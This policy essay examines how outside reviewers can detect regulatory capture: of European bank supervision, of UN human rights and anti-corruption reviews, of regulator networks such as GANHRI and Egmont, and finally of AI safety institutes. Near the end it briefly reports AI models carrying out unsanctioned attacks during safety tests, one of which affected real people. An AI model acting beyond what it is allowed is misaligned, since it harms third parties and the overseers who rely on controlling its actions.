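National officials still do much of the work. The ECB underestimated how many staff it would need, and four months after it began supervising banks it was asking for 117 more posts in the two departments that directly supervised large ones. On the teams for some of the smaller banks under its control, everyone except the coordinator initially came from the national authority. If domestic staff make a team more lenient, as the German evidence suggests, supervision of those banks changed less than the law implied.

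The smallest banks stayed under national supervision, and some risk has moved to them. In Germany, banks supervised by the ECB cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than nationally supervised banks did, with the largest cuts for risky borrowers. Almost all the risky corporate bonds in the data ended up with the smaller banks. A small bank is easier to wind up when it fails, but it may be worse at managing risk. Garicano warned in 2012 that a crisis can spread through many small lenders at once, and he wanted the new supervisor to cover essentially the whole banking system.

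Capture could also occur at the European level. Large banks that once had to win over several national supervisors can now concentrate on one. National authorities hold most of the seats on the Supervisory Board, as they did on the EBA board that rejected the Danske Bank findings. A member may still want to protect a bank from their own country.

The German results count against this worry, since the large banks lost their advantage and had not regained it by 2017. But the study compares the ECB with national supervisors, so it would not show any leniency common to both. In 2023, the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements in proportion to banks' risks and had not made enough use of its powers when banks failed to fix persistent weaknesses.

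### What it took to get there

The IMF could only advise national supervisors, and before 2008 it had praised Ireland's. Under banking union, Europe gave a central body authority over the banks themselves instead of relying on advice about their supervisors. According to Národná banka Slovenska's *Results of the comprehensive assessment*, the 13 banks that still had a capital gap in October 2014 had two weeks to present a plan and up to nine months to fill the gap. By contrast, Japan took thirteen years to give its nuclear inspectors the free access that the IAEA had recommended.

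Governments could do this without a new treaty because of a clause they had agreed at Maastricht in the early 1990s. The clause, now Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, allows them to give the ECB specific tasks in supervising banks, but only if they all agree.

They agreed because the crisis had left Spain needing help with its banks, and the countries that would pay for it wanted a supervisor they could trust. Euro area leaders made the decision in June 2012, the month Spain asked for its rescue, and finance ministers approved the plan unanimously that December. Schäuble had said openly that "we can only achieve political union if we have a crisis". The Institute of Economic Affairs article treated this as proof that he was exploiting Europe's debt problems to give the EU more power. He may well have been, but years of evidence about weak national supervision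 had not persuaded governments to give it up.

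## Can civil society tell reviewers what a government leaves out?

Few governments will hand a regulator's work to a foreign body, so most reviewers still depend on what the host shows them. Civil society groups, such as campaigners, professional associations and community organisations, can give reviewers a second account by submitting a shadow report alongside the government's own report. The Right to Education Initiative's *Shadow reports* explains that governments often stress their progress and play down their violations.

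### Three procedures

Civil society groups can report directly to the UN's treaty bodies, the expert committees that review countries on human rights. ESCR-Net's *How the reporting process works* says groups can send a report to the committee's staff three to six weeks before the session. They can also contribute earlier by privately briefing some committee members, who meet beforehand to draft questions for the government. The committee later questions officials and publishes its recommendations, called concluding observations. Groups may then report on whether the government has acted on the most urgent ones, though they often neglect this chance, according to ISHR's *Treaty Body Follow-up and Grading System*, a guide from a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders.

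The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) restricts input from outside groups more tightly. *A Practical Guide to the UPR* gives word limits of 2,815 for a single group's submission and 5,630 for a coalition's. UN staff condense all the submissions on a country into ten pages, about the length of two single-group reports. Between 2008 and 2016, they were more likely to use material that came from reputable organisations, was written in neutral language and had more groups behind it. Only governments can make recommendations, so a group has to persuade at least one to adopt its point. Groups may also speak when the UN Human Rights Council adopts the outcome, but by then the other governments have made their recommendations.

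Under the UN Convention against Corruption, which has 190 parties, a government under review can keep outsiders away from its reviewers. Two other countries, drawn by lot, check the government's self-assessment. UNODC's *Mechanism for the Review of Implementation of the United Nations Convention* (2011), which sets out the rules, requires the process to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The reviewers may visit only if the government agrees, and the rules encourage but do not require it to involve outsiders in the visit. *Including civil society perspectives in UNCAC*, published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, adds that civil society groups cannot send reports to the reviewers and the reviewers cannot ask for them. The government may pass on a group's report, but it is unlikely to choose the most damaging one.

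Civil society groups have one indirect way to reach the UN's reviewers, who may consider findings from another international anti-corruption review of the same country. For example, if a group convinced the OECD's bribery examiners of a point, the UN's reviewers could read it in the OECD's report.

UNODC, the UN office that supports these reviews, says about 95% of country visits have involved people from outside government. When Liberia and Tonga reviewed Somalia, civil society representatives took part in discussions, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Leads Somalia Anti-Corruption Review in Nairobi*. But the 95% includes visits where the outsiders were companies or academics, and the government chooses whom to invite. In U4's survey of 37 civil society representatives, 46% named the failure to invite critical groups as one of the biggest weaknesses. The sample is small and may over-represent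 people with a grievance, but the rules do allow governments to leave critical groups out.

The government must also agree to the final text, and only a summary has to be public. A UNODC official told U4 that governments had published 91 of the 164 full reports completed in the first cycle.

The rules describe the review as an intergovernmental process that must respect sovereignty, and stricter rules might have kept some countries out. The Universal Periodic Review weakens that argument, since it accepts outside reports and every UN member has agreed to take part. *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism*, by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption groups, recommends the Universal Periodic Review as a model for this reason.

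In December 2025 the parties agreed to begin a new phase of reviews in 2027. According to the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM*, the resolution encourages governments to let reviewers consider outside information and invites them to attach it to the country report. Both steps are voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline.

### From a shadow report to an executive order

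In a documented case from the Philippines, the mayor of Manila issued an executive order against artificial contraception in 2000, and the city's clinics stopped providing it. Women's groups asked the UN committee on women's rights to investigate. In its 2015 inquiry report, the committee found grave and systematic violations.

The country's regular review was due soon afterwards. Groups based a joint shadow report, *Supplementary Information on the Philippines*, on the committee's summary of its findings. The committee considered the report when drafting its list of issues and questions for the government, according to ISHR's *Engaging prior to the Treaty Body review*. In its concluding observations of July 2016, the committee told the government to carry out the inquiry's recommendations, which included better access to contraceptives and legal abortion in cases such as rape. In January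 2017 President Rodrigo Duterte signed Executive Order 12, which required government agencies to meet all unmet demand for modern family planning, but abortion remained illegal.

It is hard to say how much the shadow report contributed. The committee had already investigated the subject, so the groups were mostly making sure it followed up. Duterte had also promoted family planning as a mayor, and a 2012 law already required the government to provide it, so he may well have signed the order anyway.

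### How often do governments take up the points?

Across many countries, two studies have counted how often governments' recommendations match those of civil society groups. In *The Universal Periodic Review*, McMahon (2013) found 6,967 civil society recommendations in the UN's summaries for reviews between December 2008 and May 2012. His team compared 2,448 of them with the recommendations that governments then made. Of the 2,448, 67% had a match of some kind, but only 27% had a close one.

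The other 40% were general matches, which could be very loose. Amnesty International wanted Bahrain to allow election demonstrations. Japan recommended that Bahrain guarantee freedom of expression, association and peaceful assembly, and the researchers counted this as a match. Bahrain could have accepted Japan's recommendation and still banned an election rally. In a close match, Human Rights Watch asked Kazakhstan to cap defamation damages, and the Netherlands asked it to revise its libel law to limit such awards.

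In an earlier study, which McMahon summarises, Lawrence Moss examined 745 points that groups had raised about 16 countries in 2008. Governments made corresponding recommendations on 70% of them.

We can't tell from either rate whether a diplomat had read the groups' reports. A country commonly receives a hundred or more recommendations, so some will match a well-known complaint by coincidence. McMahon accepts that he cannot prove causation. Comparing what groups said about one country with the recommendations made to a similar neighbour would give better evidence. If the match rate barely fell, the 67% would be only weak evidence that the groups' reports influenced the recommendations.

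The studies could also understate the groups' influence. Both used the UN's summaries, so they missed groups that had lobbied embassies directly. Governments may reword a group's point to avoid seeming to repeat it.

The two studies disagree about whether countries under review were more likely to accept recommendations that matched groups' concerns. Moss found that they accepted 38% of matching recommendations and 57% of the others. McMahon found 80% acceptance for matching recommendations, against 74% for recommendations overall. Moss used a small sample from the second session ever held. McMahon's figure makes acceptance look higher because several governments could take up the same point, which could then count as both accepted and rejected. He suggests that these governments made groups' requests vaguer, which would have made them easier to accept.

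Acceptance also varied by subject. Countries accepted 94% of matching recommendations on disability but 66% of those on freedom of expression. A complaint that a minister protects an industry would probably be treated more like those on freedom of expression, if another government was willing to raise it at all.

### Nuclear, banking and money-laundering reviews

Among the large technical reviews, FATF's comes closest to hearing from civil society. The UNCAC Coalition's *Making the UNCAC's Implementation Review Mechanism more transparent, inclusive, efficient and effective* (2024) lists it among reviews with good practices that the anti-corruption convention's review should copy. FATF's assessors normally meet non-profit organisations during a visit, partly because FATF has a Recommendation on stopping terrorists from abusing charities. The assessors are therefore partly scrutinising the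 charities themselves, and may ask them little about whether the bank supervisor stands up to banks.

The IAEA's IRRS missions and the IMF's FSAP have no formal procedure for shadow reports. Their teams can meet outsiders but are not required to. The IAEA's 2007 team in Tokyo, for example, recorded no meeting with a non-governmental organisation.

A Japanese group could have told the team about Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric. In 2000 he told the Japanese authorities that TEPCO was concealing a crack in a steam dryer. Officials gave his name to TEPCO. NISA took over the case when it was created in 2001, and the public learned about it only in 2002. The handling of his complaint would have been better evidence of whether NISA was effectively independent than a minister's legal duty to put safety first.

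In May 2006 the association of inspectors at Spain's central bank wrote to the finance minister that the bank's governor was being too passive about the lending boom. The IMF published its assessment of Spain's financial system the following month, so the letter came too late for the assessors. The inspectors might have spoken to them earlier if the IMF had offered a confidential way to do so.

### Secrets, sponsors and reprisals

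Shadow reports by civil society groups may work less well for regulators than for human rights. A prisoner can describe how guards treated him, but a family living near a reactor can't tell whether an inspector ignored a faulty valve. Groups rarely see inspection files or a bank's loan book, and those watching AI safety institutes would have similar trouble getting test results. But groups can still collect court papers, count published penalties and record which officials took jobs in the industry. Even if a report based on these sources proves nothing by itself, reviewers can use it to decide which files to demand.

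A group may also have a sponsor with something to gain. A gas company could pay for a report attacking a nuclear regulator, or a bank could fund one that calls its supervisor too harsh. Such a report might still be accurate, so reviewers would do better to ask who paid for it and check its claims than to discard it. In the Americas' regional anti-corruption review, groups can answer the same questionnaire as the government, which lets reviewers compare the two accounts point by point.

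Some governments create or support organisations that praise them while posing as independent. McMahon reports anecdotal evidence of this in the Universal Periodic Review of China, Venezuela and Cuba. He says these organisations have sometimes increased the number of soft recommendations, though nobody has a reliable list of the organisations. The UN staff's preference for reputable organisations probably helps to screen them out, but it could also screen out a new group with better evidence, or an individual engineer with a complaint.

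Reviewers can rely less on reputation if they choose whom to meet. The Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, GRECO, lets the host propose interviewees, but its reviewers do their own reading first and ask for anyone important the host has left out. In a similar programme for eastern Europe and central Asia, the international secretariat organises the meetings with civil society, and officials may not attend. According to U4, the OECD's bribery examiners allow officials to sit in on meetings with outsiders as long as they do not intervene. Critics might reasonably say less in front of them.

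Some critics risk detention and even death. In September 2013 the Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she left for human rights training in Geneva, a few weeks before China's review. She had campaigned for citizens to have a say in the country's national report. She became seriously ill in custody and died in March 2014.

The treaty bodies let groups choose whether their reports are public or confidential, and GRECO accepts confidential reports too. Confidentiality protects critics but makes it harder for others to spot a false claim or a hidden sponsor. Reviewers could ask for names and funding in confidence, then look for documents that support the claim without revealing who made it. A regulator's own staff would be harder to protect this way, because if only three people worked on a case, their managers could guess which of them had talked.

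## Can a network of regulators make independence a condition of membership?

Reviewers who suspect that a regulator is too close to its industry usually have to find the proof themselves. A network of regulators can instead require applicants to show that they are independent before they receive the benefits of membership, such as shared intelligence or a voice at the United Nations. The network can then reject an applicant that lacks this evidence without having to prove that a company controls it. How well this works depends on how much regulators value membership and what the network accepts as proof.

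### Auditors and their regulators

Auditors check companies' accounts, and audit regulators inspect the auditors. In many countries, the accountancy profession long inspected auditors itself. Regulators from 18 jurisdictions founded the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) in Paris in 2006, and it now reports 57 members.

The charter that IFIAR (2013) ratified requires members to be "independent of the audit profession", a term that covers audit firms, professional bodies and organisations associated with them. It lists two indicators of independence, which are that most of the regulator's governing body should be "non-practitioners", with a cooling-off period for former auditors, and that its funding should be "free of undue influence by the audit profession".

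The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) expects applicants to have ultimate responsibility for regular inspections of the firms that audit public interest entities, such as listed companies, and for any measures that follow. A regulator that has the legal authority to inspect these firms but has not yet started can join as an Associate.

Hong Kong changed its law partly to join the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR). Its accountancy institute used to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and the government acknowledged that this kept the territory out of IFIAR. In October 2019 a separate body, the Financial Reporting Council, took over the inspections, and it joined IFIAR soon afterwards. The government also wanted the EU to recognise Hong Kong's audit oversight as equivalent to its own.

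There seems to be no public record of a refused application. IFIAR announces new members, as it did with the registrar of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, but a regulator that clearly doesn't qualify has little reason to apply, and one that was rejected would be unlikely to publicise it.

An applicant can prove much of this with its founding law, its budget and a list of its board members. These documents would not show how it treated the last large audit firm that failed an inspection. The indicators also concern independence from auditors, not from ministers, and Indonesia's member is a unit of its finance ministry. IFIAR's *Core Principles for Independent Audit Regulators* sets out more fully how a regulator should work, but allows a regulator to be a member without having put the principles into practice.

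The American member, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, shows what these indicators can miss. The law allows only two of its five board members to be accountants, and its money comes mainly from fees on listed companies and brokers. Yet between 2015 and 2017 the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The lists came from people who worked for the board or had just left it for KPMG, and prosecutors said one of them was hoping for a job at the firm. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. These few leaks show how the prospect of a job can influence staff even at a regulator whose structure looks excellent, though they do not mean that KPMG had captured the board.

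### Grading human rights commissions

National human rights commissions investigate complaints about police, prisons and ministries, so they need to be independent of the government that funds them. Their standard is the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. The principles call for a broad legal mandate, adequate funding, secure terms of office and members who reflect the diversity of their society.

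The commissions grade one another through the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI). An A means full compliance with the principles, and a B means partial compliance. Only commissions with an A can vote in the alliance, hold office there or take part directly in sessions of the UN Human Rights Council, according to ThePrint (2025). After Kenya's commission kept its A in November 2026, its chair said of the practical value, "we have audience; we can speak" (The Standard's *KNCHR retains top global human rights accreditation ahead of 2027 polls*, 2026).

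Most commissions pass. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 with an A and 27 with a B. This may reflect leniency, but weak commissions may also choose not to apply, and applicants have a strong incentive to fix obvious faults first.

The alliance reviews each commission every five years. Its accreditation committee has four members, one from a commission in each region of the world, and UN human rights staff act as its secretariat. According to GANHRI's *SCA Report Second Session 2023* (2023), the committee assesses compliance "in law and in practice". Civil society groups can send it evidence directly, which they cannot do in the UN's anti-corruption reviews.

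If the committee finds problems, it can postpone its decision, usually for a year and normally for no more than two. It can also recommend a downgrade, but the commission then keeps its A for a year while it tries to fix the faults, as GANHRI's *After the session* explains. The commission may challenge the recommendation before the alliance's Bureau, which has 16 members. Under GANHRI's *SCA Procedure for Challenge Before the Bureau* (2017), the Bureau may not consider information that the committee did not have, and must send any such information to the committee.

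In 2022 the committee postponed renewing the Australian Human Rights Commission's A grade because the government could appoint commissioners without an open selection process. The commission had listed a downgrade among the possible outcomes of its review. Within months, parliament passed a law requiring public advertising and selection on merit, which the government presented as a way to protect the A grade. The commission kept its grade. But a new government had taken office that May, and it was mostly correcting what the previous government had done.

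### India's long review

India's National Human Rights Commission has held A status since 2006, but the accreditation committee has formally raised concerns about it since 2011. The committee postponed a decision in 2016, renewed the A status in 2017, and postponed again in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 it recommended a downgrade to B.

Amnesty International's *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA’s downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025) recounts one objection, that police officers staff the commission's investigations. Many complaints to the commission are about the police, so this resembles Boeing's engineers approving Boeing's designs. The committee also objected to the commission's composition. GANHRI (2025) recorded that two of the six standing commissioners' posts were vacant, that only one was held by a woman, and that 246 of the 339 staff were men. Anyone can verify these figures,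 but they are poor evidence of whether the commission would stand up to a minister, and its use of police investigators is much more direct evidence.

The commission called the grounds for the downgrade "wholly unjustifiable, unreasonable, unsustainable and arbitrary", according to The Wire's *NHRC India's Downgrade in Geneva Will Be a Humiliation*. Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA’s downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025) reports that the commission challenged the recommendation with the support of the commissions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. Jordan's commission had faced questions from the same committee in early 2023, so it may have had its own reasons to want a less demanding committee.

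The Bureau rejected the challenge in December 2025. A board of peers had upheld an unwelcome finding against a large member, whereas the heads of Europe's bank supervisors had rejected their staff's findings on Danske Bank. But the decision did not itself change the grade. The case went back to the committee, which moved the final review from March to November 2026, according to Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026). India's commission had therefore kept its A grade for well over a year after the committee recommended removing it.

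In a lecture in December 2026, Justice Ujjal Bhuyan of India's Supreme Court cited the recommendation as evidence of the commission's decline. *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (Joshi, 2026) quotes him speaking as if the downgrade had been accepted, but does not give the outcome of the November review. His own criticisms were mostly about the commission's conduct. *SC judge Justice Ujjal Bhuyan questions NHRC’s inaction during Manipur violence* (Anand) reports his view that the commission could have opened its own inquiry into ethnic violence that killed 217 people. The recommendation gave a domestic critic an official source to cite, even though the government had not acted on it.

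### When the law and the practice differ

The Palestinian human rights commission still has no law of its own, and there has been no working legislature to pass one since 2007. In November 2026 the accreditation committee nevertheless recommended that it keep its A status. According to Wattan News Agency's *لجنة الاعتماد الدولية توصي بإعادة اعتماد الهيئة المستقلة لحقوق الإنسان بالتصنيف «أ»* (2026), the committee praised the commission for pursuing violations whoever was responsible, raising sensitive cases in public and going to court. It also urged the commission to keep pressing for a law and for stable public funding.

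This seems a sensible way to weigh conduct against law, but it leaves the committee much discretion. The Palestinian commission had chaired the committee in 2023, and a suspicious observer might wonder whether the committee would have been as understanding with a commission it knew less well.

Nepal's commission also kept its A status while some legal weaknesses remained. The committee recommended downgrading it in October 2022, which the commission contested. In March 2025 the committee recommended an A while still encouraging legal reforms to protect the commission's independence, according to Asia Pacific Forum's *Asia Pacific NHRIs reviewed at latest SCA session* (2025). A commission cannot pass laws, so downgrading it for a parliament's delay would be harsh, but the government has less reason to hurry the reforms once the A is secure.

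Governments can also use a good grade for publicity. The grade is supposed to measure a watchdog's independence from the state, but Egypt's council used it to praise the state when it kept its A in 2025, announcing that the decision reflected recognition of "Egypt's efforts to strengthen its human rights framework" (National Council for Human Rights' *NCHR Welcomes GANHRI’s SCA Decision to Maintain Its “A” Status*, 2025).

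### Who checks the laboratories' checkers?

Accreditation bodies for laboratories look more closely at one another's daily work. A manufacturer may need a test result that buyers abroad will trust, so a national accreditation body examines a testing laboratory's methods and watches its staff carry out tests. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation launched in 2000.

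A team of evaluators from other countries visits an accreditation body, normally at least once every four years. They read its files and accompany its assessors to laboratories to see whether the assessors catch mistakes. Other members of the network then decide whether the body may join or remain. If they accept it, they treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own. If it loses that recognition, its country's exporters may have to pay for their tests again abroad, so companies as well as officials have a reason to want the body to pass.

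Watching assessors at work is a better check on conduct than reading a statute. But the host knows the evaluators are coming, so its assessors may be stricter that week. Here too, evaluators may be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment in return.

The laboratories themselves must meet ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing and calibration. They may not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise their impartiality. They must keep looking for risks to it, including from ownership, staff and relationships, and show how they remove or reduce any they find. Clients can still pay laboratories for tests, so a reviewer would want to know what happens when an important client dislikes the result.

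ISO/IEC 17020 covers bodies that inspect products, installations or processes. Its 2012 edition distinguishes them by how closely they are tied to what they inspect:

| Type | Position of the inspection body |
|---|---|
| A | Independent of the parties involved, with no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the items it inspects |
| B | A separate part of an organisation involved with such items, inspecting only for that organisation |
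| C | Part of an organisation involved with such items, able to inspect for others too, with safeguards to keep the two roles apart |

All three types of inspection body can gain accreditation, because an in-house inspector may do useful work if everyone knows who employs her. Customers can see from the label how much separation to expect, but even a type A body may depend on repeat business from the companies it inspects. AI safety institutes have no comparable standard.

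### What it costs to shut a member out

The Egmont Group, founded in 1995, connects more than 170 financial intelligence units, which handle banks' reports of suspicious transactions. It requires members to be operationally independent and gives them a secure channel for exchanging information. Existing members sponsor each applicant and visit it before the group decides whether to admit it.

In July 2017 the group suspended Nigeria's unit, which sat inside the country's anti-corruption police, the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission. Members were concerned about the unit's lack of autonomy and about leaks of confidential information. The suspension cut the unit off from the secure channel, and the group threatened to expel it if nothing changed. In July 2018 Nigeria enacted a law making the unit autonomous, and the group lifted the suspension that September. International pressure rarely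 changes a regulator's legal position within fourteen months. The law alone could not guarantee the unit's analysts freedom from political interference.

The suspension also hurt other members, because a foreign unit tracing stolen Nigerian money could no longer use the group's channel to ask its Nigerian counterpart for help. A permanent break would mainly have benefited criminals. A network whose members rely on each other's information will therefore hesitate to expel anyone. Exclusion may also cut a regulator off from the colleagues most likely to encourage reform.

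GANHRI can act against a commission without expelling it. If a commission's circumstances change, GANHRI's committee can review it without waiting five years, and in early 2023 GANHRI opened special reviews of the institutions of Russia and Myanmar (GANHRI, 2023). Amendments to its statute also allow GANHRI to suspend commissions with an A or B grade, or remove their accreditation. A commission downgraded to B loses its vote but stays in contact with its peers.

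Exclusion is even harder when other members depend on a unit's information. FinCEN, the American unit, receives more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, and other countries' investigators would lose a great deal without its help. If FinCEN lost its independence, the Egmont Group would have good reason to keep its objections private. India is the most populous country in the world, but its human rights commission holds no comparable files that other commissions need for their own cases, so they would lose less by being strict with it.

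## How could anyone tell that an AI safety institute had been captured?

GANHRI and the Egmont Group can reject applicants because each has a written definition of independence for its members. The government institutes that test advanced AI models also have a network, but it has no such definition. An institute that had come to serve the developers whose models it tests would also be harder to spot than a captured bank supervisor, because it issues no licences or fines that anyone could count.

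### Two testers and one regulator

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's technology department and has no statute of its own. Companies let it test models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from the institute.

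The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST traces the institute to a 2023 executive order, and no act of Congress defines its job. By November 2026 its name had changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

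CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI, its British counterpart. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year government loan. By its count, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

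Both institutes have agreements with the leading American developers. CAISI signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The British government has broad memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. According to AISI, each includes a commitment to work with the institute. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications.

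The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a company to withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A reviewer could judge the AI Office much as FATF's assessors judge a bank supervisor, by counting penalties and reading the files behind them.

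Developers also have more to gain from capturing the AI Office. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had privileged access to the drafting of the code of practice that spells out their duties under the Act. The innocent explanation is that the drafters needed to hear from the companies that would have to follow the code.

A developer has less to gain from capturing a tester without powers, but it can still cite the institute's tests as a sign that its model is safe, and the institute's methods may end up in later laws. Helping the industry is part of the American institute's official job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in government. One of its tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation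 of American technologies by foreign governments".

### What the Network does

All three bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with institutes from countries such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in 2025.

Members run joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare their results. The exercise that AISI described in July 2025 dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. Such an exercise could show that one institute's methods produce oddly favourable results, much as Europe's nuclear stress tests showed which regulators had skipped a calculation. But the stated aim of the exercise AISI described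 was to improve methods, and an institute could take part honestly while being lenient with a developer at home.

The Network has also tried to agree on good practice. It reported on points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, and returned to the subject in Seoul in July. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) had reported in April that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the Seoul meeting. A shared method would help a reviewer a little. For example, AISI has found that limiting an AI agent's computing power changes how capable it appears, so a low limit can make a model look less dangerous. If members agreed always to publish the limit, a reviewer could ask why a report had left it out.

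All of this is about measuring models. AISI's summaries of the Network's work don't mention who funds a member, where its staff used to work, or who can stop it from publishing. Some members have also agreed to exchange staff. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced in May 2026 that an agreement between the British and Australian institutes would allow this. An Australian on exchange might see far more of the British institute than a review team does in a week, but reporting on its independence would not be her job.

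### What developer capture would look like

In 2024, for the paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems governments work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the influence of company money on academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned officials being swayed by the industry's high status.

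The paper records opinions, mostly about American policy, and does not test whether any particular body was captured. Still, a body does not need legal powers to be captured through any of these channels. An institute could serve a developer well, without falsifying a result, by studying only the risks that the developer is happy to discuss.

A reviewer could look for the signs below at a testing institute. Each has an innocent explanation, so the second column matters most.

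| Sign | Evidence a reviewer would need | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff move to and from developers | Dates of moves and job offers, shareholdings, and records of who stayed out of which test | Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for a developer |
| Developers lend staff to the institute | Who pays them, which files they see, and whether they work on their employer's models | The institute needs a rare skill for a short project |
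| A developer sets the scope or timing of tests | The first test plan, the final one, and the messages in between | The developer knows its model best, or has to limit access for security |
| A developer controls publication | The agreement's terms on review and consent, with drafts from before and after the company's comments | Details could help criminals or reveal trade secrets |
| The institute withholds or softens findings | Internal results set beside the published ones | The company needs time to fix a fault, or has pointed out a real mistake |
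| Developers provide money, computing or free use of models | Its value, and what the institute would have to stop doing without it | Large tests are expensive, and free use saves taxpayers money |
| Some companies get gentler treatment | The same tests, depth and publication rules compared across companies | Some models are more dangerous, or some companies give less access |
| Developers release models before tests end | Dates of access, first warning, final result and release | The institute was slow, or the release was limited or minor |

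A single sign of capture is weak evidence, so a reviewer would check whether several signs involve the same company and whether the institute had technical reasons for its choices. The most useful evidence would probably come from a dispute in which a developer had asked the institute to change a finding. The reviewer could trace that finding from the first draft to the published version, which the IAEA's team never did in Tokyo.

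### People and money

Moves between institutes and developers are easy to document. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. AISI reported in early 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025.

None of this shows that anyone did a company a favour. Agarwal's study of American bank examiners found that states whose examiners often moved into finance were, if anything, stricter. But former employees of a private AI company may still own shares in it, possibly worth a great deal. Neither institute seems to publish a record of these holdings or of which staff have stayed out of tests on a former employer. No secondment from a developer to either institute is publicly known.

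The British and American governments fund their institutes, but some developers also back the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme for outside research. The programme had reached £27 million by February 2026, and its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The grants do not pay for AISI's tests, and they support work that companies might otherwise neglect, but the backing gives AISI another reason to stay on good terms with companies it examines. It is also unclear who pays when AISI runs a very large test on a company's own system.

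NIST has a separate consortium for companies, universities and others interested in measuring AI. By May 2026 it had about 280 members, and its six working groups include one on testing and evaluation. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Developers are only one of many kinds of member, but without such records outsiders would not know if a developer had talked the group out of an awkward measurement.

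### Tests and what reaches the public

The agreements should show who decides what to test and who may block a report. The US government has largely kept its agreements private. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May 2026 that the administration had not disclosed their details. In September, the administration reached an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for information, but later that autumn the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents about the voluntary testing framework (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The British memoranda are public, but they deal mainly with cooperation and include little about who makes the final decision on a test or a report.

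At least one model clearly reached AISI late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and, according to Time magazine, gave it to AISI only afterwards. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a public pledge on safety. Google had labelled the first release experimental, which may explain the delay, but the public could already use the model. AISI had no power to insist on earlier access, so the case reflects more on Google. It would count against AISI only if the institute had agreed to the delay or kept quiet about a problem it later found.

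Even when a test finishes in time, its results may reach the public late. The British and American institutes published their joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models, AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its results inside government and with AI companies.

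AISI has since published many findings that developers would not have chosen to advertise. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during one of AISI's own tests. That report was also awkward for AISI because the incident affected real people and organisations. A thoroughly captured tester would be unlikely to publish either report, but the reports do not rule out milder influence, because outsiders cannot compare them with earlier drafts.

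AISI's list of posts shows a more puzzling pattern. Up to late October 2026, every American model named in its titles and summaries came from Anthropic or OpenAI. None came from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, although AISI had announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with AISI too, so kinder treatment of partners would not by itself explain the pattern. Perhaps those two companies gave more access or had the models with the most worrying skills. Some of the general reports also cover other companies' models. AISI could settle the matter by publishing a list of what it tested, when, and whether a report followed.

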